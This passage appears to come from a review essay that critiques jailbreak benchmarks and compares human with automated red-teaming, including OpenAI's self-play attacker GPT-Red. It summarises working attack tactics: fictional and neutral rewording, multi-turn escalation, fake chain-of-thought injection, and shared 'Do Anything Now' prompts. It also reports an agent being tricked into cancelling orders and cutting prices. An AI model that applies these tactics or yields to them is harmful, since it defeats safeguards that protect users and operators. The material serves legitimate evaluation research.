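The gap of 83 percentage points probably exaggerates the repetition in AdvBench, though the 24 bomb requests confirm that the repetition is real. Golchin and Wetter describe GSM8K as a lenient comparison, because nobody expects maths problems to be as varied as attacks, but the way the problems are written makes it harsher. A typical maths problem tells a small story with its own people and objects, while an AdvBench item is a single command, often with the same opening words as dozens of others. Short texts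 that start alike can get similar embeddings even when the requests differ. Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model partly to limit this effect.

They also take duplication as a sign that the items are not "out-of-distribution", by which they mean unlike everyday prompts. This doesn't follow, because they measured how similar the items are to one another, not to everyday prompts. A set of 500 near-identical messages in an obscure cipher would still be nothing like everyday prompts.

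### Small samples

Near-copies do damage the statistics. A model that has learned to refuse requests about bombs gets credit for it 24 times, and the dataset contains less information than its size implies. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that the common jailbreak datasets are small to begin with, typically 100 to 500 prompts. If a share *p* of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the standard error of the ASR is approximately

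√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In their example, 75 of 150 attacks succeed. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150), or about 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Two models could differ by several points on such a test by chance. If AdvBench's 520 items were independent, the 95% margin around a rate of 50% would be about 4 points either way. Counting each group of near-copies as one item leaves 207 items and widens the margin to about 7 points.

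Many researchers use only part of a dataset, sometimes as few as 40 or 50 items, and often don't explain how they chose the items. Differences in set-up add more noise. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one Llama model with several reasonable settings, the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

A confidence interval also covers only new prompts of the same kind as those in the dataset. Beyer and colleagues note that real-world prompts won't necessarily come from that distribution, so the true uncertainty is larger.

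Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small datasets. Some attacks need so much compute that many universities could not do the research with a larger set. The attack from the AdvBench paper, for example, takes 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) per prompt at its usual settings. If an effect is large, 50 prompts can be enough to demonstrate it.

### Rewording the requests

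Golchin and Wetter found a fairly large effect from rewording harmful requests to imply their aim without stating it. They gave GPT-5.1 eight pairs of original and reworded requests as examples and had it reword the rest, intending to keep the aim and all relevant details the same. Ten models from eight companies then answered both versions. A reworded request counted as a success if the answer was unsafe and practical, meaning that somebody could apply it in the real world with reasonable adjustments.

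The test used the reduced AdvBench set of 207 items, so near-copies can't explain the result. The researchers had developed their method on AdvBench and HarmBench. They added StrongREJECT, minus the 25 items it shares with AdvBench, to see whether the effect carried over to a dataset they had not used. The table gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) across the ten models after one rewording.

| Dataset | Items | Original wording | Reworded |
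|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

No model resisted the reworded requests well. The lowest rate with reworded requests was 70.5%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1 on HarmBench. The highest rate with the original wording was 36%, for Grok 4 on the same dataset.

A test with blunt wording could still be useful if it ranked models correctly, and the published scores allow a rough check. On HarmBench, GPT-4o had the joint lowest ASR with the original wording, at 0.5%, and the highest with the reworded requests, at 89%. A Spearman rank correlation is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Between the original and reworded scores, it is about −0.1 for HarmBench, 0.2 for AdvBench and 0.4 for StrongREJECT. With only ten models, none of these correlations can be distinguished from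 zero, and some of the original scores differ by a single item. Still, scores on the plain requests were a poor guide to which models would resist the reworded ones.

### What the rewording changed

Golchin and Wetter attribute the rise in attack success rate to the removal of triggering cues. But when GPT-5.1 reworded the requests, it both replaced openly harmful terms with neutral or descriptive ones and moved real people, institutions and situations into an invented setting such as a game. Fictional framing is an old jailbreak tactic that works on its own, and Tava's trained attacker came to rely on it. The reworded requests can also be much longer than the originals.

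Golchin and Wetter tested only the original requests and versions with both neutral words and a fictional setting. To separate the effects of the two changes, researchers would also need to test each one alone. If neutral words alone produced most of the increase, Golchin and Wetter's explanation would hold. If the fictional setting produced most of it with all the cues still in place, they would mostly have confirmed that a familiar tactic still works.

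An informal exercise in the 2023 AdvBench paper comes closer to testing a change of wording alone. One of the researchers took the requests on which the string attack had failed against GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one. Nearly all of the attacks then succeeded. The reworded requests still carried the attack strings, and the model is long out of date, but the exercise suggests that small changes of wording can matter.

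It also raises a doubt about the list of cues, because one substitution that often helped was to add the word "tutorial", which Golchin and Wetter give as an example of a contextual cue. They classified words by their connotations and did not measure how much each one contributes to refusals, so a word that looks like a trigger to a reader may not make a particular model more likely to refuse.

### GPT-5.1 as both writer and judge

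GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged the answers. For each item, GPT-4o first described the original harmful aim, and GPT-5.1 compared the answer with that description. If the rewording had lost the aim, GPT-5.1 was supposed to rate the answer as safer. Because it was checking its own rewording, a misunderstanding that affected the rewording could also affect the judgement.

Golchin and Wetter had three human experts rate 100 randomly chosen answers. The judge agreed with the majority of the experts on 90% of answers for safety and 94% for practicality. The experts agreed with one another less often, on average 82% for safety and 77% for practicality.

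The 90% agreement between the judge and the experts is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it seems, because the judge rated 88% of the answers to the reworded AdvBench requests unsafe. If the experts saw the same proportion in their sample, a judge that called every answer unsafe would have agreed with them 88% of the time. But errors on this scale could not produce the main result. Even if the judge had wrongly called the answer unsafe in every disagreement, the attack success rate would fall only from 88% to about 78%, compared with 4% for the original wording.

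The disagreement among the experts may be a bigger problem. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, so the published averages imply that the experts split on 27 of the 100 answers for safety and on 34 for practicality. The judge, GPT-5.1, called at least 98% of the unsafe answers practical on every dataset. It is often hard to tell whether advice about an invented world would help somebody commit a real crime, and the judge's nearly uniform ratings seem to reflect much less of that difficulty than the experts' votes do. The experts also rated only the answers, so no human checked whether rewording the requests had changed their meaning.

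Other work suggests that judges can be unreliable. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's judge with StrongREJECT's on more than five million answers, and the two differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. They recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack, as Golchin and Wetter did. The StrongREJECT paper found that earlier evaluation methods substantially overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgement. A benchmark's judge can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, even if the benchmark's wording makes the model look safer, and these errors may not cancel out.

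Golchin and Wetter both work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that published the same argument on its blog as *The AI Safety Illusion*. Labelbox stands to gain if customers decide the free public datasets are inadequate. That is no reason to dismiss the figures, especially as the researchers published their prompts and settings so others could repeat the test.

### No real attacks in the comparison

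Calling a dataset unrealistic requires some idea of what real attacks look like. Golchin and Wetter give three defining properties: real attacks hide their intent, are carefully crafted to get past filters, and differ from everyday prompts. They take these properties from earlier work, including Ken Thompson's 1984 paper on trust in software, a 2002 book by the hacker Kevin Mitnick, and research on fooling image classifiers. Of the works they cite for these properties, only the red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues is about people attacking a language model.

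The paper compares the datasets with maths problems but not with any collection of attacks on AI systems, so its claim that even minimally skilled attackers rarely use such open language is an assumption. The claim is plausible for people whose first request has failed, but less obviously true of first attempts or of people who don't expect a refusal. The definition also rules out blunt requests as realistic attacks in advance, however often people send them, because it requires an attack to hide its intent. Only records of what people send to deployed systems can show how common blunt requests are.

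### A list of requests without the disguise

Mazeika and colleagues have a good reply to the charge of unrealistic wording, since HarmBench relies on attack methods to disguise its requests. The 10.55% in Golchin and Wetter's table comes from HarmBench's requests without those attacks. The reworded requests are attack prompts, so their 79.10% should be compared with the scores of other attack methods. HarmBench's own results for GPT-4 Turbo already showed a gap of about this size between plain requests and refined attack prompts.

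Golchin and Wetter compared the rewording only with plain requests. To show that a full HarmBench test overstates safety, they would also have had to run HarmBench's attack methods on the same ten models and find that these methods worked much less often than the rewording.

Results from *JailbreakBench* also suggest that the source of a request matters less when the request is used in an attack. *JailbreakBench* tested three attack methods on behaviours from AdvBench, from HarmBench and its predecessor, and on 55 behaviours written for the benchmark. Success rates were fairly consistent across the sources. In many cases the new behaviours had the lowest rates, whereas AdvBench's items should have had lower rates if their wording made models unusually quick to refuse even under attack. The comparison is rough because it included only 18 AdvBench items and the sources had different mixes of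 topics.

The reply doesn't apply when people use the list without the attacks. *Self-ReSET* (2026), a paper on training models to recover from unsafe reasoning, uses HarmBench's 400 text behaviours and StrongREJECT as "direct harmful benchmarks", to test defences against prompts with clearly malicious keywords. That description is accurate, but the paper also describes the 400 behaviours as a test of robustness to a wide range of harmful attacks, which a list of undisguised requests can't test. Golchin and Wetter's criticism applies fully to this second use. A refusal rate on plain requests measures only how often a model refuses plain requests, so presenting it as resistance to attack is misleading.

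### The datasets or the refusal training?

A model that refuses a plain request but answers the same request in other words has a weakness, regardless of who wrote the test. The plain datasets measured the refusals correctly, but they can't reveal this weakness, and a developer who trains and tests on similar text may never notice it.

Golchin and Wetter suspect that this has already happened inside AI companies. They argue that internal tests and safety training probably rely on the same cues, because the rewording worked on every model they tried and the companies had judged these models reasonably safe. But they had no access to the companies' internal data, and the same pattern would appear if all ten models shared a weakness to fictional framing. Beyer and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the lack of variety in public datasets can leave blind spots and helps explain why simple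 changes, such as translating a request into another language, have worked as jailbreaks.

The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), a separate project with a similar design, supports the view that refusals depend too much on wording. It rewrites harmful requests in forms such as literary criticism, theological commentary and bureaucratic interpretation. The rewritten versions were riskier than the originals in every hazard category. This is the closest thing to a replication of Golchin and Wetter's result, and it has the same limitation, since changing a request's form both removes cues and adds a disguise. Nobody seems to have published a direct rerun of the original study on the models of late 2026, or a detailed rebuttal.

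If models react to alarming words, they should also refuse harmless requests that contain them, such as a question about stabbing a balloon, which researchers call over-refusal. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with better scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal. Reliance on alarming words would produce this pattern, but so would a general difference in caution, with some models refusing all doubtful requests and others answering them. A better test would check whether the models that most often refuse harmless requests containing alarming words are also the ones most affected by rewording.

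Another finding by Desai and colleagues fits less well with Golchin and Wetter's account. If refusal benchmarks mainly measured sensitivity to the same kind of cue, they should rank models similarly. But the rankings on different refusal benchmarks, including HarmBench, often correlated only weakly. The scoring method clearly influenced the rankings. Across benchmarks for refusal, reasoning and comprehension, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues do not treat the weak correlations as proof of bad design, because refusal may have several distinct parts. Still, a model's rank on one refusal benchmark may be a poor guide to its rank on another, even when the prompts are not disguised.

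### Old templates and puzzle prompts

Some public datasets do contain attack prompts with the disguise included. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) describe a filter they built at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, to screen messages to public-service chatbots. They argue that popular collections of jailbreaks rely on outdated, repetitive templates, such as the "Do Anything Now" family, which many filters already recognise. The harmless messages in these collections are also often very simple, such as greetings and factual questions. A filter that looks for a few suspicious words can therefore score well on these collections, even though it misses new attacks and blocks legitimate instructions in real use.

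Le and colleagues are just as critical of HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust, two large collections from online competitions. People wrote these prompts, and many are ingenious, but the players were solving a puzzle, such as making a model print a particular phrase. Someone who wants to steal a company's data has a different goal and may use different methods. Le and colleagues warn that a filter could learn the style of the game and still miss such attacks. By this argument, human-written prompts make a benchmark realistic only if the writers' goals resemble those of the attackers it is meant to represent.

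For their own test, Le and colleagues picked 770 harmless messages from the real traffic of Singapore's public-service chatbots, including legitimate instructions that looked like attacks, and added 159 attacks. Of two small classifiers that other developers had built to detect attacks, PromptGuard caught only 25 of the 159 and ProtectAI's model caught only 63. A general-purpose Gemini model with detailed instructions caught 138.

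These results are consistent with the claim that older filters don't work well against newer attacks. But none of the 159 attacks came from the chatbots' users. Le and colleagues generated them automatically with PAIR, using GPT-4o as both attacker and judge, and chose the types of attack from recent research papers.

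## Evidence from trials of people against automated attackers

Four trials published between 2024 and 2026 compare people with automated attackers. People did far better in two, and automation did better in the other two. Much of this conflict comes from differences in the trials' rules, particularly how many messages an attack could take, how much feedback the attacker got, and whether the researchers measured people individually or as a group.

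### Conversations against single messages

By 2024, several new defences had pushed the success rate of automated attacks on HarmBench close to zero. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such defences would also stop people. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which does red teaming for clients. They chose four defences, all applied to Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model while deliberately disturbing its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to break off a harmful answer partway through.

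The goals were 240 HarmBench behaviours, excluding those about copyright. Most of the human attackers had tested at least three leading language models before the models were released. They worked in an ordinary chat window, could send as many messages as they liked, and had up to 30 minutes for each behaviour. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success.

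The automated side consisted of six attacks, including PAIR and GPTFuzzer, run at HarmBench's default settings. All six put the whole attack into a single message. Two also used the model's internal workings, which the people couldn't see. For both sides, an attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both classified it as one.

| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | All six automated attacks combined |
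|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

These figures are shares of behaviours, and the last column counts a behaviour as broken if any of the six attacks worked. People beat that combined figure by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Against CYGNET, they succeeded on 70.4% of behaviours. Li and colleagues didn't run the automated attacks on CYGNET because it is a closed system, but its developers had reported a 0% success rate for several of them, possibly with different settings.

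The number of messages could account for much of the gap. Of the people's successful attacks on HarmBench behaviours, 91.6% took more than one message. If the other 8.4% were spread evenly across the defences, people would have succeeded with a single message on about 4% of behaviours against RR, 6% against LAT and 7% against DERTA. All three rates are lower than those of the combined automated attacks. This calculation is unfair to the people, who had no reason to fit an attack into one message, but it means the trial can't show that people are better at the task the automated attacks were given.

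Crescendo, an automated attack that can hold a conversation, would have been a better comparison with human attackers, but Li and colleagues left it out because its code wasn't yet available. They warn readers not to treat their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior. They also point out that people cost far more than automated attacks. At 30 minutes per behaviour, testing one defence on all 240 behaviours could take 120 hours of skilled work, although the successful attacks took only 13 to 17 minutes on average.

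The trial is more informative about whether a low automated score predicts resistance to people. RR, LAT and DERTA ranked in the same order against both kinds of attacker, so the automated scores weren't useless. But the gap between RR and LAT grew from less than 2 points under the combined automated attacks to almost 24 under human attacks. CYGNET had the best automated scores of the four but did much worse than RR against people. A developer who chose a defence by its automated score could easily have picked one that was weaker against people.

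The testers also changed their methods to suit the defence. One reported that they relied on a trick against CYGNET, found it nearly useless against LAT, and worked out a replacement. Another had a chatbot write supporting material, so the human attacks had some automated help.

Li and colleagues released 537 of the successful conversations as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), after removing the models' answers and any sensitive or export-controlled material. It contains 2,912 prompts, an average of more than five per conversation. The testers labelled each conversation with its main tactic, using a list of seven that Scale AI had built up in its commercial work, so the tactics were familiar to professionals. But one of them, a series of messages that each seem harmless and gradually add up to a harmful request, can't appear in a benchmark that allows only one message. It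 therefore counts as a creative attack against such a benchmark, even though professionals already know it.

A smaller test used a model from which the researchers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge through a technique called unlearning. Across 43 questions, people recovered the missing answers more often than the six automated attacks combined, by 25.6 percentage points. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity. They had 240 hours in total and could pick which questions to work on, so this result isn't comparable with those on HarmBench.

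### People who typed and people who wrote scripts

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using much more data in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. The data came from Crucible, a free practice site run by their employer, Dreadnode. Each challenge asks the user to defeat a protected language model, for example by getting it to reveal a secret. Users can type into a chat window or send messages with a program, and the site supplies sample code for the program.

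Each pair of one user and one challenge counted as solved if the user eventually succeeded. Users solved 69.5% of the pairs in which they automated at least some attempts, compared with 47.6% of those in which they did everything by hand. Only 347 pairs, about 5% of the total, involved any automation. Users solved 76.9% of the 160 pairs in which they used automation throughout, and 63.1% of the 187 in which they combined automated and manual attempts.

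"Automated" here mostly describes how the messages were sent. The researchers labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had 10 or fewer. A statistical classifier and two language models sorted the less obvious sessions. In an automated session, a person may have thought of the attack and then written a script to try hundreds of variations. The trial therefore compares people who used scripts with people who typed, and doesn't show that a machine could have come up with the attacks.

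The users also chose their own method. Someone who writes a script for attacking a language model probably knows more about the subject than the average visitor and is probably more determined. Many visitors were neither expert nor persistent. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41% of users never solved anything. A person who sent three messages out of curiosity and left would count as a failure of the manual approach.

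Selection could also make automation look less effective than it is. Some users may have turned to a script only after failing by hand, so scripts would have been used disproportionately on the hardest challenges. This might be why the mixed approach did worse than automation alone, or the people who automated from the start may have been more skilled. To separate the effect of the script from that of the person, researchers would have to assign the methods at random or compare the same users with and without scripts.

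Automation did better on most challenges, especially those that reward a systematic search through many possibilities. Mulla and colleagues report that manual attackers sometimes did better on challenges that called for creative reasoning, and that on certain such challenges they were often 5.2 times faster when they succeeded. These times run from the first message to the solution and include any breaks, so a user who stopped for the night would look very slow.

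Dreadnode builds automated red-teaming tools and Scale AI supplies human red teamers, and each company's trial favoured its own approach. Each company designed its own trial and reported the results itself, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

### A prize contest against a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes a trial with a more even set-up. The researchers tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Using adaptive methods, which change the attack in response to the defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

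Automated search exposed most of these weaknesses without human attackers, including many that tests with fixed attacks had missed. On the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, a fixed template succeeded 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist such attacks, while an automated search succeeded 96% of the time. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the template never worked, with or without any of the seven added defences. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one.

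The search program keeps a collection of attacks and repeatedly uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve some of them. It tries each new version on the target system. A second language model, the critic, comments on the result and scores it from 1 to 10, and the program uses this feedback in later rounds. The program could send up to 800 queries to the target in each scenario, though its success rate usually stopped rising after 100 to 200.

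To test human attackers, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text that the AI agent would encounter while doing a task for someone else, and they could see its reasoning and actions before trying again. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. AgentDojo automatically checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task, and human judges handled appeals.

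The contest and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and in most cases a defence. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

### How a crowd reaches 100%

The collective figure is what the researchers get by treating all the contestants as one attacker. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

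1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A large crowd can succeed almost every time even if none of its members is a reliable attacker. If 500 people attack a system and each independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. With 50 people, it is 39.5%. Real contestants aren't fully independent, because many try the same well-known tricks, and this reduces the benefit of adding more people.

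The contest had an advantage over the search in total queries. Nasr and colleagues plotted success against the number of queries, but for the contestants that number was a limit per person. If 100 people made 50 attempts each, they would have sent 5,000 queries in total, compared with at most 800 for the search. The search also ran only once per scenario, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would have helped it considerably.

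Individual contestants' results were much closer to the search's than the comparison of 100% against 69% suggests. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison is rough because these three may not have put the same effort into every scenario, but it suggests that one run of the search was about as good as a strong contestant.

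The success rate in the same contest is very low when measured per submission. In one challenge, contestants attacked GPT-5 Mini protected by a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Only 0.2% or 0.3% of their submissions worked, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do. When the results are pooled, a single working submission counts as a complete success.

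Success rates per submission are also misleading. The contest rewarded short attacks, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions, and many of those presumably failed. In another challenge, 32.5% of submissions worked when a detector was protecting the model, compared with 12.8% when it wasn't. This is probably because different people took part in the two versions, or because they had practised on one before trying the other, rather than because the detector helped the attackers.

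Which figure a developer should use depends on who is likely to attack. A public chatbot may face thousands of people who share whatever works, so many others can soon use an attack that one person finds. The pooled figure is more relevant in that case. A company worried about a single intruder with limited time would learn more from the results for individuals.

### An attacker trained by OpenAI

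In July 2026, OpenAI described an automated attacker that beat people by a wide margin (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The researchers started from GPT-5.5, which was then OpenAI's best model, and trained it mainly for prompt injection. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of one of its main models.

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which the attacker and its targets train against each other. In each round, the training program picks a task for the target model, such as searching the web, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the target to send out private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target and revises it based on the result. It submits a final version when it stops revising or runs out of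 time. The program rejects attacks that a real outsider couldn't have carried out. It rewards GPT-Red for reaching the goal and the target for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, then updates both models.

Training against several targets at once was important. An attacker trained against a single target often settled on a narrow group of attacks, like the attackers in Tava's experiments. A varied set of targets pushed it to search for each target's weakness. In one early run with nine targets, attacks that worked on one model often failed on others. The researchers judged the variety of the finished GPT-Red's attacks mainly by reading examples.

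To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI built its own copy of the scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. The target was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

Ordinary GPT-5.5, which wasn't trained as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target. It did considerably better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. Some of GPT-Red's advantage over people therefore came from being able to experiment on the target, and some came from its training. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of people behind the 13%, the time they spent or the number of attempts they made, so we can't tell from it whether they and the models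 had comparable resources.

The 13% also seems to measure something different from the 100% that people achieved in the earlier contest. Wallace and colleagues call it an average attack success rate, and GPT-Red's attacks replaced the human-written attack in each scenario. This suggests that the 13% represents typical human attacks rather than the crowd's best result. If so, pooling the contestants' results would have raised it, perhaps by a lot.

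OpenAI built the GPT-Red attacker, ran the replica and reported the results. It is keeping GPT-Red private to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The researchers say in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it has missed.

### What GPT-Red was not good at

GPT-Red had less training on attacks that take several messages, attacks hidden in images, and jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at extended conversations and limited with images, and that OpenAI will keep using human testers for both. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports the same weaknesses and adds that human testers keep catching things GPT-Red misses.

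These weaknesses help explain why the 2026 result differs from the 2024 one. Scale AI's testers did best at jailbreaks over several messages, while GPT-Red's 84% comes from prompt injections in material that an agent reads. Prompt injection suits automation fairly well because the attacker usually has one piece of text to improve, and a program can often check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In a long conversation, the attacker has to choose what to say at every turn and may not know for several messages whether the approach is working.

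GPT-Red has also succeeded outside a benchmark. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent that talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The demonstration had no human competitor, and a real attacker would seldom have such a simulation.

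### From machine attacks to human attacks

If automated attackers find roughly the same weaknesses as people, a model trained on machine-written attacks should also resist human ones. OpenAI has some evidence that this happens. It trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red. When GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in the replica contest, its success rate was below 4%. OpenAI also replayed the human-written attacks from the public contest on GPT-5.6. None of them worked, although the automatic grader wrongly marked one as a success.

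This is encouraging for automation, because GPT-5.6 resisted attacks that people had written for scenarios outside its training. But GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its training on GPT-Red's attacks, so that training may not fully explain the result. The replayed attacks were also static, written by people who never saw GPT-5.6 and couldn't adjust to it. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues examined show that a perfect score on old attacks can mean little. A better test would have new contestants attack GPT-5.6 directly, with time to learn how it behaves.

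### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

The automated attackers in these trials are several generations apart. Li and colleagues used methods available in 2024 at their default settings. A year later, Nasr and colleagues used a frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite attacks in a long search. By 2026, OpenAI was training an attacker with the resources of a major model. A finding that people beat the automated attackers of 2024 may not hold for those of 2026.

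GPT-Red's development gives some idea of how much the attacker's ability matters. Researchers tested successive versions of an attacker and a defender from the same training run against each other. Early attackers did poorly, and later ones did better against almost every defender. In a separate test, GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 used the same tools to try to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new successes. A tester who used only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that the harder scenarios were safe.

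Target models also improve. Attacks saved from GPT-Red's training worked up to nearly twice as often on some earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. According to The Next Web, more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against an older GPT-5 model and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6. An attack success rate therefore depends on how strong the attacker is relative to the target, and the same automated method can be much less successful a year later if nobody upgrades the model that writes the attacks.

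Outside testers may struggle to keep up, since capable models often refuse to write attacks. A tester can sometimes jailbreak such a model and then have it attack other models, or occasionally itself. This takes extra effort, and the jailbreak may stop working whenever the developer updates the model.

### What each trial held equal

The table sets out the main differences between the trials.

| Trial | People | Automated attacker | How people's results were counted | Result |
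|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Professionals, 30 minutes each, many messages | Six methods, one message per attack | Up to three people per behaviour | People 52–88%, machines 8–68% |
| Mulla and colleagues, 2025 | Anyone who signed up, no set time | Scripts that users ran | Each user on each challenge | By hand 47.6%, with automation 69.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Contestants of mixed skill, with feedback | One search of up to 800 queries | All contestants together | People 100%, machine 69% |
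| Wallace and colleagues, 2026 | Contestants from a public contest | Specially trained model that tested its attacks | Apparently an average over attacks | People 13%, machine 84% |

The people tested differ greatly in skill from one row to the next. Scale AI's testers attack models for a living, while Crucible's users included many who never solved a challenge. Nasr and colleagues warn that averaging over everyone in an open contest can make people look weaker than they are, because many of the attempts come from beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly. But that average may matter to a developer who expects attacks mainly from ordinary users.

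There is no obvious way to give human and automated attackers equal budgets. If both get the same number of queries, a person who thinks for ten minutes before each message has an advantage over a program that relies on trying many versions. The program benefits from equal time, because it can send thousands of messages while the person types a few. Spending is also hard to compare, because GPT-Red's training was extremely expensive but OpenAI can spread that cost over every model it tests, whereas human testers must be paid again for each new model.

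It would be easier to give people and automated attackers the same feedback, which affects how often attacks succeed. In an experiment on a simpler kind of attack, OpenAI's researchers gave the same attacker model the same number of queries under two conditions. The model succeeded more often when it saw each result before writing the next attack than when it wrote the attacks independently, and the difference grew with the number of queries. A trial that lets one side revise its attacks while the other gets a single try is therefore partly measuring the value of feedback.

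### Who finds new tactics

You can't tell from a success rate whether either side used a tactic that benchmark developers had missed. Nasr and colleagues skimmed the attacks their search program produced and saw no strategy that was completely new to the research literature or the internet. The program had tried disguises such as unusual encodings, other languages and imitation system messages. It broke well-known defences by adapting familiar tactics to them.

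GPT-Red is stronger evidence that machines can invent attacks. Later in its training, after simpler attacks had become less effective, it began writing text that imitates the target model's private reasoning. The target may then treat this text as its own earlier conclusions. OpenAI calls this a fake chain of thought. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was new when their system found it, although other researchers discovered it at about the same time. OpenAI reports that such attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

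This counts against the claim that automation can only repeat what people have taught it. Any benchmark whose developers didn't know about the tactic would have missed it, whether a person or a machine found it first. But one example can't show how often machines find new tactics, and people could find this one too, since the other researchers did.

To learn what automation misses, researchers would need to report which scenarios each side broke, as well as how many. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues gives a partial answer. The crowd broke all 29 scenarios, including about nine that the automated search did not. Those nine might have required a kind of attack that the program never tried, or just more attempts than it was given.

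OpenAI reports that GPT-Red failed in 16% of scenarios and people succeeded in 13%, but these figures barely limit how many scenarios both broke. If both are shares of the same scenarios, GPT-Red could have broken every scenario that people broke. It is also arithmetically possible, though very unlikely, that it broke none of them.

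## Evidence from attacks on deployed systems

Records of real attacks suggest that many attackers aren't inventive, although the complaint that benchmarks miss creative attacks assumes they are. Attackers often make a plain request, make up an excuse when the model refuses, or divide a harmful project into ordinary-looking tasks. These methods don't take much imagination, but a benchmark that judges one answer to one harmful prompt can't represent a project that runs over dozens of sessions.

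The records come from prompts and conversations that researchers collected online, from AI companies' reports on misuse, and from professionals who test AI products.

### Jailbreaks that people shared online

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them as such. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

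Many of the jailbreaks were variations on one another. A program sorted them into 131 groups of similar prompts, or about 11 per group if every prompt belonged to one. This suggests that people often copied and adapted prompts, but the estimate is rough. The total of 1,405 adds up counts from 14 sources, so a prompt that appeared on two sites apparently counts twice.

The prompts were long, averaging 555 tokens, and often combined several tactics, so the number of groups (131) can't be compared with WildTeaming's count of individual tactics.

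Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 posted only one. But 28 accounts (3.5%) kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. They produced nine prompts each on average, or about 250 in total, which is 18% of the collection.

Five of the most effective prompts worked on 95% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. That doesn't show how long people used it, because a prompt can stay online after people stop using it.

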